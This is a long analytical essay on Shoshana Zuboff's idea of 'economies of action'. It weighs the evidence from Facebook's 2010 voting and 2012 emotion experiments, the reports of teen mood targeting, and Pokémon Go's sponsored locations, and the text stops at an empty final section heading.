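# Shoshana Zuboff on economies of action: tuning, herding and conditioning behavior at scale

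## Why Zuboff says companies move from predicting behavior to shaping it

"Economies of action" is Shoshana Zuboff's term for what a company gains by influencing what people do as well as watching it. She argues that the easiest behavior to predict is behavior the company has helped to bring about. The term comes from *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), her book about Google, Facebook and the firms that adopted their business model. Zuboff, a social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, has written about computers and power since the 1980s.

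Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behavior for profit. She distinguishes it from digital technology itself and from ordinary capitalism, which includes firms that collect data with permission and only to improve their products. She argues that surveillance capitalism grew up alongside ordinary capitalism, and that competitive pressure pushed it from predicting behavior to intervening in it.

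### From leftover data to better predictions

In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, a short version of her argument for the journal New Labor Forum, Zuboff recounts how Google first treated its search logs as waste, then found that these records of user behavior could improve the search engine. At that stage users got back all the value they had created, so Google had nothing left over to sell. Under pressure from impatient investors after the dot-com crash, Google began using the logs in 2001 to match advertisements to searches, a choice it had previously left to advertisers. Its revenue rose from $86 million that year to $3.2 billion in 2004.

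Zuboff bases her terms on this episode. *Behavioral surplus* is data about people's behavior beyond what a company needs to run or improve its service. The company uses it to make *prediction products*, which are calculations of what a person or group will do, such as the chance that a user will click on an ad. It sells these to other businesses in *behavioral futures markets*, where buyers pay according to what they expect people to do. Google's ad auctions were the first of these markets. The word "futures" fits loosely, because an advertiser buys only the chance of a click, whereas a buyer of wheat futures gets a contract for wheat.

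Sellers in such a market compete on the quality of their predictions, and Zuboff describes three ways to improve them. The first is to collect more data, which she calls economies of scale. When volume no longer gives an edge, companies seek more varied data, which she calls economies of scope. They extend collection from the screen to cars, kitchens and streets, and they gather more intimate data, such as mood and personality inferred from a voice or a face. But even this data only records what people have already done. The surest way to predict behavior, she writes, is "to intervene at its source and shape it," which she calls economies of action. She calls the competitive pressure behind the second and third steps the *prediction imperative*.

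Zuboff explains the move to intervention partly through Hal Varian, Google's chief economist for many years, who pointed out that data by itself "can only measure correlation, not causality." Suppose that people who see an ad for running shoes buy more running shoes than people who don't. The ad may have persuaded them, or the system may have picked out people who were already shopping for shoes. You can't tell which from past records, however many you have. You can find out by showing the ad to a random half of the shoppers and comparing what the two halves buy, because apart from the ad they differ only by chance. Varian therefore advised experimenting, and doing it continuously, since online the whole process can run automatically. Google's teams run thousands of such "A/B tests" on layouts, buttons and fonts.

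Varian was explaining how a company finds out which version of something works better. Zuboff takes his phrase about continuously improving the system to mean closing the gap between prediction and observation until the prediction is nearly certain. Her reading is partly justified, because every A/B test is a small intervention that teaches the company how to influence people's behavior. A company that can make money by using that knowledge probably will. But Varian's remark doesn't show that the company has any reason to continue until the outcome is certain.

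### Tuning, herding and conditioning

Chapter 10 of the book, "Make Them Dance," sets out three methods: tuning, herding and conditioning. Zuboff says the engineers and data scientists she interviewed identified them, though she named the first two herself.

*Tuning* shapes behavior through cues, timing and the way choices are presented, often without the person noticing. A website tunes visitors toward accepting its tracking cookies when it makes them click through many obscure pages to refuse. Zuboff takes much of this idea from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who define a "nudge" as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people choose. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the fruit salad in front of the pudding. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to serve the interests of the person nudged, at least as experts judge them.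 In Zuboff's account, companies use the same mechanism to serve whoever designed the choice.

*Herding* means controlling key parts of a person's immediate situation so that other actions become impossible or less likely. A software developer gave Zuboff the example of a refrigerator that locks itself because its owner shouldn't be eating. Her starker example is a lender or insurer that shuts off a car's engine over a missed payment.

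*Conditioning* makes chosen behavior more frequent by rewarding it. Zuboff draws on the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner, who waited for an animal to do what he wanted on its own and then rewarded it. A pigeon might learn to peck a button twice for a pellet of grain. By varying the schedule of rewards, Skinner could train precise routines, and he imagined a "technology of behavior" for whole human populations. Zuboff argues that companies can now use phones and wearable devices both to observe people's behavior and to reward it. The chief data scientist of an education company told her that its app records what users do, sorts the behavior into good and bad, and applies "treatments" or "data pellets" to encourage the good. The company also tests which behaviors are profitable for it.

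Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge in *Nudge* (2008) helps distinguish tuning from herding and conditioning. In a part Zuboff does not quote, they say that a nudge forbids no options and does not significantly change people's economic incentives. A company that removes an option is herding, and one that rewards people with discounts or prizes has moved toward conditioning. Real products combine the three methods, as Zuboff expects.

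Zuboff grants that none of this is new in kind. Social situations are already full of tuning, as in her example of a classroom where every seat faces the teacher, and advertisers have always used suggestion and social comparison. But she thinks a network of cheap sensors and software can now monitor and shape behavior automatically, all the time, with "unprecedented accuracy, intimacy, and effectiveness." Accuracy and intimacy depend largely on what the machines collect, but effectiveness is a claim about results.

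### Why hidden influence troubles her

Zuboff's moral objection does not depend on how large the effects are. In her account, economies of scale and scope take away people's right to decide what others know about them, and economies of action target their power to decide what to do. She says this threatens "the right to the future tense," a person's ability to imagine, intend and promise a future and then act on it, free of illegitimate forces working outside their awareness.

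Zuboff argues, roughly, that people can govern their own conduct only if they can notice an influence, weigh it and refuse it. The companies design their methods to bypass awareness, so people never get the chance to refuse. Since neither the people affected nor any democratic body agreed to this, the companies have given themselves the power. In an interview with the Observer columnist John Naughton, *'The goal is to automate us'* (2019), she said that by circumventing awareness, these processes "eliminate any possibility of self-determination."

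Zuboff's premises don't show that unnoticed influence alone destroys autonomy, since cafeterias and classrooms also influence people unnoticed without destroying theirs. Her argument needs further conditions, which she usually supplies: the influence serves someone else's profit, the company knows far more about the person than the person knows about it, and it hides what it is doing. With these conditions, her complaint looks much like the ordinary complaint against manipulation, which can be serious even when the manipulation mostly fails.

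The point about awareness also fits her three methods unevenly, and it fits tuning best. With herding, a driver whose engine won't start knows that something has happened, so when herding is wrong, the problem seems closer to coercion. With conditioning, most people can see the badge or discount they are working toward, even if they can't see why the company chose to reward that behavior.

### What the engineers told her

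Much of the book's evidence about companies' intentions comes from anonymous interviews. Between 2012 and 2015, Zuboff interviewed 52 data scientists from 19 companies, mostly in Silicon Valley, and promised them confidentiality. She began with a few well-regarded specialists, who introduced her to colleagues. She also read patents, earnings calls and speeches, but the most quotable lines in chapter 10 come from the interviews.

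The best-known quotation is from the chief data scientist of a national drugstore chain, who described digital nudges toward behavior the company favors. "You can make people do things with this technology," he said, and even if it is "just 5% of people," those people have done something they otherwise would not have done. He concluded that "to some extent" there was a loss of self-control. He is frank about the purpose of the nudges, but his statement is very weak evidence of their effect, since he introduces the 5% with "even if" and Zuboff reports no test behind it. He was also describing his own work, and people who build such systems have some reason to think well of them.

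Zuboff also attributes two of the quotations inconsistently. In the book, the education company's data scientist says, "The goal of everything we do is to change people's actual behavior at scale." In her New Labor Forum essay, she attributes the line to a software engineer who specializes in the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). The remark about writing the music and letting the music "make them dance" comes from a software developer in the book and from a data scientist in her conversation with Naughton. The differences may be editing slips or reflect the industry's fluid job titles, but readers can't check because the speakers are anonymous.

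Some of Zuboff's evidence is public, including a study by researchers in Texas and Florida who found that thirteen activity-monitor apps used many of the techniques that clinicians use to change behavior. The study doesn't show how well the techniques work in these apps, and people who buy a fitness tracker generally want it to change what they do.

Still, there is little reason to doubt that companies try to shape behavior. The interviews, the apps and Varian's open enthusiasm for constant experiments all suggest that they do, and companies have an obvious commercial motive.

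### Better odds and guaranteed outcomes

Zuboff says that the prediction imperative drives companies toward "guaranteed outcomes." She takes the phrase from a research director at the business advisory firm Gartner, who expected the internet of things to move business models from guaranteed performance to guaranteed outcomes. She reasons that a company can guarantee an outcome only if it has the power to make it happen. The remark, as she quotes it, does not mention human behavior, and a supplier might equally guarantee the output of a machine. But whether the profit motive leads toward certainty is still a good question.

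Suppose an advertiser pays a platform $1 per click, and 1,000 people see the ad. If 1% of them click, the platform earns $10. If better wording and timing raise the click rate to 1.5%, it earns $15, even though 985 of the 1,000 people still don't click. Over a billion showings, the same improvement would bring in an extra $5 million, which gives a company good reason to employ many skilled people to find it.

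Each half-point increase in the click rate is worth $5, whether the rate rises from 1% to 1.5% or from 98% to 98.5%, so the company has no special reason to aim for certainty. A sensible company raises the rate only while the next improvement costs less than it brings in. Competition may change how far it goes, since a rival with a 2% click rate can outbid it for space, but does not require it to reach 100%.

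The case also counts against the idea that intervention is profitable because it makes people predictable. When the click rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the platform makes more money, but each person becomes slightly harder to predict. Someone who forecasts "no click" for everybody is right about 990 of 1,000 people at the first rate and 985 at the second. The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, rises from 0.0099 to about 0.0148. It would not fall below its starting level until more than 99% of people clicked.

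Zuboff could reply that advertisers buy clicks in bulk, and the total does become more predictable. If people click independently of one another, the typical chance variation in the total falls from about 31% of the expected number to about 26%. But most of the extra $5 still comes from causing clicks, and very little from predicting them. Her economic argument therefore gives companies a strong motive to influence people but, at least in advertising, a much weaker one to control them. The motive to control may be stronger where a single outcome matters a lot to the buyer, such as a lender who wants to repossess a car.

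Three claims, then, are easy to run together, and Zuboff's language often does so, passing from "influence" to "modify" to "automate us" within a page or two:

1. Companies attempt to change what people do.
2. They have some effect, meaning that people act differently from how they would have acted otherwise.
3. They control behavior, meaning that they can reliably get most of the people they target to do what the company has chosen.

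Interviews, patents and business plans can show that a company tried to shape behavior. Showing that it had an effect requires a comparison, ideally a randomized experiment, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Control requires far more than an effect, because the effects must be large, dependable and hard for people to shake off. The platform in the example tried to shape behavior and had an effect, but it is nowhere near control. Zuboff warns that in the field of ubiquitous computing "projections frequently outrun actual results," which is hard to reconcile with the talk of guarantees.

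### Her view since 2019

Zuboff has not retreated from her position. El País ran its December 2025 interview with her under a headline stating that AI is surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand." That places AI within the same economic order but adds no claim about how well anyone can use it to steer behavior.

Her essay in the same newspaper, *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (July 2026), uses a harsher label in its headline, "Big Tech's totalitarians-for-profit." In 2019 Zuboff had argued that comparing these companies to totalitarian states makes them harder to understand. Totalitarian regimes, she wrote, used violence and wanted people's souls. Instrumentarian power, her term for the capacity to know and shape behavior for other people's ends, worked through behavior modification and was in many ways totalitarianism's "precise opposite."

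The two positions may be compatible, since the newer phrase describes a group of powerful people and the older analysis described a kind of power. But the harm has also changed. The summary under the 2026 headline accuses corporate power brokers of using algorithms to trap citizens in information overload and misinformation, and it calls for abolishing business practices that do such harm, as societies abolished child labor and slavery. Misinformation affects what people believe, whereas the power Zuboff described in 2019 was "radically indifferent" to people's meanings and motives, so long as they did the profitable thing.

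## Tuning: the Facebook voting and emotion experiments

Zuboff's main evidence that tuning works on a large scale comes from two experiments Facebook ran on its users. In 2010 the company tried to get Americans to vote, and in 2012 it changed the emotional tone of what people read. Unlike Zuboff's interviews, these randomized experiments can measure the size of the company's effect.

### The 2010 voting message

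On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly divided its adult American visitors into three groups (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60.1 million people got a banner at the top of their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the home page. The banner encouraged them to vote and included a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and small pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. A second group of 611,044 people got the banner without the friends' pictures, and a control group of 613,096 got no banner.

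Since people can click the button without voting, the team matched about 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than in the control group, or about four extra voters per thousand. The banner without faces made no measurable difference to turnout. The faces also raised clicks on the button from 17.96% to 20.04%. That increase is about five times the rise in turnout, so most of the extra clicks did not come with an extra vote. Zuboff reports the clicks and the estimated total of extra votes, but not the 0.39-point increase in turnout.

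The huge sample makes the turnout result look more precise than it is. Only 1% of users were in the control group, and if the team matched them to voting records at the same rate as other users, it had records for about 63,000 of them. The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the banner directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. That is one extra vote per thousand of the roughly 60 million people who saw it, compared with four per thousand among matched users. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains how the team reached the 60,000 estimate. The team multiplied the effect by the number of matched users who saw the banner, then scaled up because it had records for only about 40% of registered voters. This method treats the effect as zero for people the team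 could not match, for example because of nicknames or typing errors. If the banner worked equally well on everyone who saw it, the total would be nearer 230,000.

The larger published figure, about 280,000 indirect votes, is an estimate of the additional votes cast by friends of people who saw the banner. The team classed the pairs who interacted most on Facebook as "close friends," about ten per user, and compared people whose close friend had seen the faces with people whose close friend was in the control group. Each close friend who had seen the faces raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. The team multiplied this by the number of close friends per user and the number of users to get 282,000 votes. Ordinary Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting.

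To check whether chance could explain the result, the researchers kept the friendships and votes as they were and had a computer reassign the banner at random many times. By chance alone, 95% of these assignments gave estimates between −0.181 and +0.174 points. The actual estimate is only slightly outside that range. Chance could have produced an apparent gain of nearly 190,000 votes, so 280,000 is a rough figure. The researchers also thought some of the influence probably came from friends talking face to face.

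Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, with about 15 million matched users. Turnout differed by 0.17 percentage points, which could have been chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the difference to 0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44. They estimate that the messages produced 90,000 votes directly, with an interval of about 11,000 to 160,000, and another 180,000 through close friends. They defined close friends more strictly this time, which left about five per person. The result makes it more likely that the 2010 effect was real and small.

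### A week of altered feeds

From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook withheld some posts by friends from the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which tested whether emotions can spread through text alone. Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and negative posts were defined the same way. Whenever someone opened the feed, the system dropped each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. People could still see the posts on their friends' own pages. Each group had a matching control group, for which Facebook dropped a similar share of posts regardless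 of their emotional content.

The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in what people wrote that week. The table gives the differences from the control groups, with standardized effect sizes in parentheses.

| What Facebook withheld | Positive words per 1,000 | Negative words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | 1 fewer (0.02) | 0.4 more (0.001) |
| Some negative posts | 0.6 more (0.008) | 0.7 fewer (0.02) |

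Overall, about 36 words in every thousand were positive and 16 were negative. An effect size of 0.02 is very small. If word use follows a bell curve, a random person from the group that lost positive posts would use a smaller share of positive words than a random person from its control group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing.

People also wrote less during the experiment, producing 3.3% fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones. This may have been the more useful result for Facebook, which depends on people posting.

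Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions "influence our own moods," but they only counted words and never asked anyone about their mood. People can change their words without feeling any different. Someone whose friends are all complaining about the weather may complain too, or may decide it is a bad day to post about a holiday. Counting words also misses their context, since "not happy" contains a positive word. The researchers point out that the word lists correlate with other measures of well-being. This makes the lists useful for some purposes, but it doesn't show that a difference of one word in a thousand reflects a change in feeling.

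They also argue that imitation alone can't explain the results, because withholding positive posts led people to write more negative words as well as fewer positive ones. But withholding positive posts raises the share of negative posts in a feed, so people who simply copied the tone around them would change in both ways. A separate study, *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), found that rain affected the emotional content of users' posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. That supports the idea that emotional expression spreads, but this study also measured only what people wrote.

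Zuboff is more careful here than the researchers, writing that the tone of people's posts changed "whether or not users felt happier or sadder."

### Visible posts and hidden selection

Her description of the treatment is less careful. She says one group saw "mostly positive" messages and the other "predominantly negative" ones. Before the experiment, 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and 22.4% a negative one. Even if Facebook removed 90% of the positive posts, the maximum in the experiment, negative posts would make up at most 39% of those left. "Mostly positive" is closer to the truth, but largely because nearly half of all posts were already positive.

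She also calls the cues in both experiments "subliminal." In psychology, a subliminal cue is one that people can't consciously perceive, such as a word that flashes by too fast to read. Users could see the voting banner, which was at the top of the page, and the posts in the emotion experiment, which were ordinary posts by friends. They didn't know that Facebook had left some posts out for a test, or that other people were getting a different banner. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* describes people as taking part "unwittingly," which is more accurate.

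The difference matters because Zuboff says that evading awareness was "critical" to Facebook's success. Neither experiment tested this, since neither included a group that knew about the manipulation. Evading awareness seems unlikely to have been critical in the voting experiment, because the banner worked only when people could see which of their friends had voted. It may have mattered more in the emotion experiment, where people might well have reacted differently if they had known that Facebook was filtering their friends' posts by mood.

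Zuboff's complaint about consent is stronger. Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the authors worked, decided that the study fell outside its ethics program because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on human subjects, but worried that its practices were "not fully consistent" with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

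Some ethicists defended the study by arguing that Facebook adjusts feeds all the time, so anyone who objected to the experiment should also object to the normal service. Zuboff accepts the comparison and objects to both. She has a point, because a rule that covered only published research would let the company run the same tests without publishing the results.

### When small effects add up

Zuboff concedes that the emotional effect was "measurable, if weak." But she takes up the researchers' argument that in a population as large as Facebook's, even small effects "can have large aggregated consequences." Whether they do depends on whether the total affects anything important.

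A small increase in turnout can decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a reminder raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, showing it only to about 138,000 supporters of his opponent, Al Gore, would have been enough to cancel that lead. But most elections aren't that close. Among six million voters, a lead of two percentage points is 120,000 votes. To overturn it the same way, a company would have to show the reminder to about 31 million supporters of the losing side, several times the number of people voting.

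The reminder also has to favor one side. The 2010 message affected liberals and conservatives equally, according to James Fowler, one of the researchers, in Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout*, so a company that wanted to tilt a result would have to show it selectively. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, recalls that in 2012 this was a "running joke" at the company. In a 2017 Guardian column, which the trade magazine B&T reprinted as *Ex-Facebook Exec*, he wrote that Facebook could "easily throw the election" by showing reminders only in certain counties of a swing state. "Easily" is too strong unless the race is very close, and the joke isn't evidence that anyone tried it. But there is a real risk in a close race, and outsiders would have trouble detecting the attempt.

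Reminders might matter more in obscure elections. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) describes an experiment with go-vote reminders in a simulated Facebook. Among the 267 people who saw them, the number who had heard of an upcoming special election rose from 55 to 131, while in a control group of the same size it rose from 44 to 50. The study did not measure actual votes, and the 2010 button clicks are a reason to expect a much smaller effect on voting.

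Small effects that add up across many users still give a company no control over any particular person. Facebook changed the total number of votes in 2010, but it could not tell which four people in a thousand had voted because of the banner, nor could it have chosen someone beforehand and relied on the banner to make them vote. In the emotion experiment, even the total effect is less clearly important. Kramer and colleagues calculate that their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Spread across all of Facebook's users, these expressions don't decide anything the way votes do. They might matter for public health, as the researchers suggest, but only if the words reflect how people feel.

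### Several weeks without Facebook

Small effects might also add up over time in the same person. The emotion experiment lasted a week and removed only some posts, whereas Facebook adjusts people's feeds for years. No published experiment has followed people for that long, but one tested a much larger change and asked people directly how they felt.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest to deactivate for only the first week. Afterward they asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

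People who stayed off Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three answers. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for testing many outcomes. Psychological treatments typically improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had slightly less than a quarter of that effect.

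This suggests that Facebook makes people feel slightly worse on average. Facebook probably cheers some people up and makes others miserable, and an average can hide both. The result also doesn't limit what the company could do if it tried, since a feed designed to depress its readers might do more harm than the ordinary one. The participants were willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week, knew they were in an experiment, and spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps. Still, if Facebook strongly affected its users' moods, several weeks without it would probably have made more difference.

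### Selling advertisers access to teenagers' moods

Zuboff connects these experiments to advertising through a confidential Facebook document that The Australian reported on in 2017. According to Vice's *Facebook Has to Keep Apologizing for Its Business Model*, Facebook had prepared the 23-page document for a major Australian bank. It covered 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. Facebook claimed in it that by monitoring young people's posts, pictures and activity, the company could work out when they felt "stressed," "defeated," "anxious" or "useless." The document also described how moods changed over the week, with Monday to Thursday for "building confidence" and the weekend for "broadcasting achievements."

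Zuboff takes this as evidence of a serious effort to strengthen the weak effect in the emotion experiment by catching people at their most vulnerable. Facebook denied this in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), stating that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state." It said a researcher had done the analysis with anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target ads. The weekly pattern fits that account, but the claim to know when young people feel useless fits it less well, and a bank would have had little use for that knowledge unless it could act on it.

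Zuboff counters the denial with García Martínez's column, in which she says he described "the routine application of such practices" and accused Facebook of "lying through their teeth." The column is more guarded. García Martínez had not seen the document and wrote, "There's nothing in the trade I know of that targets ads at emotions." He accused Facebook of lying only if it meant to suggest that such targeting was not even possible. But he doubted that the company would have made such a pitch without telling the advertiser how to carry it out.

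Better evidence against the denial appeared in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. She said the company could identify when 13-to-17-year-olds felt worthless or like failures, and shared this with advertisers. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing, she said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, that was "a really good time to try and sell her a beauty product." In her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she called emotional targeting "widespread" throughout her years at Facebook. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has dismissed her memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations.

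Wynn-Williams worked closely with top executives, but she did not run the advertising system. In her written answers, she cites a patent application on inferring personality from people's communications and a guide for marketers on how to "tap into emotions," but neither shows that an advertiser reached a teenager who was feeling low.

In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senate Judiciary Committee chairman Grassley (2025) quoted internal messages that are harder to explain away. As executives discussed how to respond to The Australian, policy chief Joel Kaplan asked whether they "can't confirm that we don't target on the basis of insecurity" or feelings. "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer. This could mean Facebook did such targeting, or that the two men didn't know what advertisers could do with its tools. Either way, Facebook's public denial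 was more confident than the two men were in private.

Together, the document, the testimony and the messages make it likely that Facebook at least promoted its knowledge of young people's moods to advertisers. But none of them includes a test of whether an ad works better on a teenager who feels like a failure, and the strongest claims about what Facebook could detect come from a document meant to impress a client.

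## Herding and conditioning: Pokémon Go and connected cars

Pokémon Go is Zuboff's main example of herding and conditioning. While the two Facebook experiments changed what people saw on a screen, the game got people to walk to particular places, and businesses at some of those places paid for the visitors. Niantic, which started inside Google, released the mobile game in July 2016. Within a week it was the most downloaded app in the United States.

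### How Pokémon Go moves people

The game uses the phone's location to draw a map of the real streets around the player. Virtual creatures called Pokémon appear on the map, and the player has to walk up to one to catch it. The map also marks real sites such as parks and shops as "PokéStops", where players collect supplies, or "gyms", where they fight other players' Pokémon. Players earn points and virtual goods by catching Pokémon, and they reach higher levels with enough points. The original goal was to collect all 151 kinds.

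Anyone can make a PokéStop more attractive by buying a "lure," a virtual item that makes more Pokémon appear there for a while. A business can also pay Niantic for a PokéStop or gym of its own. According to Niantic's *Sponsored Locations for Business*, players can see a sponsored location from about 500 meters away but must come within 40 to 50 meters to collect its rewards, and Niantic counts a visit only when they do. Businesses could also schedule extra game activity for times when they wanted more customers. PYMNTS's *Niantic Charges Pokémon GO Sponsors Up To 50 Cents Per Visitor* reports that sponsors with pay-per-visit deals paid less than 50 cents for each player who came on a given day.

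The rewards are conditioning. Niantic tells businesses in *Best Practices for Driving Foot Traffic* that players "are incentivized to visit" sponsored locations. Niantic also herds players by deciding where the rewards are. A player who needs supplies has to go to a PokéStop, and if the nearest one is at a McDonald's, a trip to McDonald's becomes more likely. This is much weaker than locking someone's refrigerator, because Niantic closes off options only inside the game. The player can still walk past, play somewhere else or put the phone away.

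Niantic charged Pokémon Go's sponsors per visit, much as Google charges advertisers per click. Zuboff therefore calls "sponsored locations" a euphemism for a behavioral futures market, this time in physical space, and describes the sponsors as the game's "actual customers." She lists 12,000 Starbucks stores, 10,500 Sprint outlets and, in Japan, 30,000 McDonald's restaurants. The McDonald's figure is about ten times too high, since Fortune (2016) reported that the deal covered nearly 3,000 restaurants.

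The comparison with Google's ads is apt, but it weakens Zuboff's claim that Niantic sold something close to guaranteed outcomes. A sponsor that pays per visit pays only for the players who turn up, so Niantic carries the risk that few will. A visit also doesn't guarantee a sale, since a player who collects the rewards from the sidewalk and leaves counts the same as one who orders lunch.

### What businesses gained

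Zuboff's only sales figures for a place that players visited come from a pizza bar in Queens, New York. The owner spent about $10 on lures, and food and drink sales rose 30% over the game's first weekend and were later reported to be 70% above average. The bar probably attracted players, but it was one business at the height of a craze, and reporters had little reason to write about bars whose sales didn't rise. The bar also wasn't a sponsor; its owner had bought an ordinary item that any player could buy.

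Niantic's own figures cover more businesses. AR Insider's *How Can AR Drive Local Foot Traffic* (2021) repeats the company's claims that 73% of players leave their regular walking routes to reach in-game goals and that 58% have bought something at a commercial location. It also reports that 7-Eleven's revenue rose by an average of 10.5% when the chain hosted game events. A player who buys a drink at a 7-Eleven might have bought one anyway, so the 58% figure is weak evidence that the game caused purchases. The revenue figure is more useful, but it comes from marketing material that doesn't give a baseline for the increase.

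In *The Impact of an Augmented-Reality Game on Local Businesses*, Pamuru and colleagues (2021) made a better comparison, between Houston restaurants that happened to be within reach of the game's sites at launch and those that weren't. They used online reviews to estimate how much business each group gained, as ISB's *The Pokemon Go Effect on Restaurant Business* explains. Restaurants within 40 meters of a PokéStop gained almost 5% compared with others nearby, according to McGill's *Pokémon Go and the fortunes of local businesses*.

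That is a worthwhile gain for a restaurant, but it means about five extra customers for every hundred. Some of them may have come from the restaurant next door, in which case the game created little new business. Reviews are also an uncertain measure of customer numbers, and another comparison of restaurants with and without PokéStops nearby found a slight drop in Yelp reviews. These restaurants hadn't paid for their PokéStops, so a sponsor that scheduled events and offered discounts might have done better.

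In *Pokémon GO as an Advertising Platform*, Dunham, Xu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 small businesses in a sponsorship program that charged $1 a day for a PokéStop or $2 for a gym. Twenty reported more foot traffic, but 19, including eight of those 20, were uncertain whether the program worked. One game store described dedicated players who drove up, took part in a battle and left without coming in. If anything, the sample should lean in the program's favor, because Niantic funded the research and nearly all the participants already played the game.

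### How long the extra walking lasted

Researchers have measured players' steps far more carefully than their spending. Howe, Suharlim and colleagues (2016), in *Gotta catch'em all! Pokémon GO and physical activity among young adults*, used step counts stored on people's iPhones. Players took an average of 955 extra steps a day in the first week after installing the game, but by the sixth week they were back to their earlier level. The first-week figure may be too high because people had to carry their phones to play. The phones counted steps only when people carried them, as Medical Xpress' *Pokemon Go moderately improves physical activity among adults* (2016) points out.

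Althoff, White and Horvitz (2016), in *Influence of Pokémon Go on Physical Activity*, measured steps with Microsoft Band wristbands and identified likely players from their web searches, such as searches for a guide to the game. In the 30 days after the first such search, 792 players averaged 192 more steps a day than before, a rise of about 3%, while a comparison group averaged 50 fewer. The 50 keenest players, who had made at least ten such searches, added 1,473 steps a day, or 26%. Activity in both groups of players began to fall after three or four weeks, though the keenest players stayed above their starting level.

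Players varied widely around these averages. The researchers also counted how many people averaged 8,000 steps a day, roughly the official guideline for physical activity. Among all players, the share barely changed, from 22.0% to 21.9%. Among the keenest, it rose from 12.2% to 31.7%, a large increase that still left more than two-thirds below the guideline. These players were keen by choice, so the game would not necessarily have had the same effect on everyone else.

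Later studies mostly find that players walk more. *Effects of Pokémon GO on Physical Activity and Psychological and Social Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports positive effects in 19 of 27 studies. In *Step Counts of Middle-Aged and Elderly Adults*, Hino, Asami and Lee (2019) followed 46 players aged 40 or over in Yokohama, who kept up their step counts in winter while similar non-players walked less. But the habit doesn't seem to spread beyond the game. Gabbiadini, Sagioglou and Greitemeyer (2018), in *Original dataset used in the article*, surveyed 981 people and concluded that the extra activity was just the exercise the game requires.

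Step counts show how strongly the game's rewards changed daily behavior. For most players the change was modest, and for many it faded within weeks. Step counts can't show whether Niantic steered people to shops, since a player could walk the same distance as before by a different route.

### What the players knew

Zuboff argues that Pokémon Go players see only the game on their screens and not the "game about a game," in which Niantic directs them toward paying businesses "just beyond the rim of individual awareness." This is her reply to the objection that players know the game is sending them places, play it for that reason, and can stop whenever they like.

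Niantic did not keep this entirely secret. A week after the launch, *Pokemon Go Will Soon Have Ads* (Addady, 2016) reported that businesses would pay according to how many visits the game brought them. Sponsored stops at chains such as McDonald's and Starbucks also carried their sponsors' branding. But few players read business news, and Niantic could have disclosed more. Zuboff notes that when Senator Al Franken asked about its privacy practices, Niantic mentioned sponsored locations once in its seven-page answer and did not mention payment per visit.

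Zuboff is probably right that many players didn't know Niantic earned money when they walked into a Starbucks. But the influence didn't depend on their ignorance. A player goes to a sponsored gym because it is a gym, and would have much the same reason to go after learning who paid for it. The hidden payment is a good reason to require clear labels, but it doesn't show that Niantic bypassed the players' ability to choose.

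People who never played had a stronger complaint, because they had agreed to nothing and had no app to delete. Zuboff tells of a man named David whose doorbell rang five times in one evening because strangers wanted to catch a Pokémon in his backyard.

### Who paid for Pokémon Go

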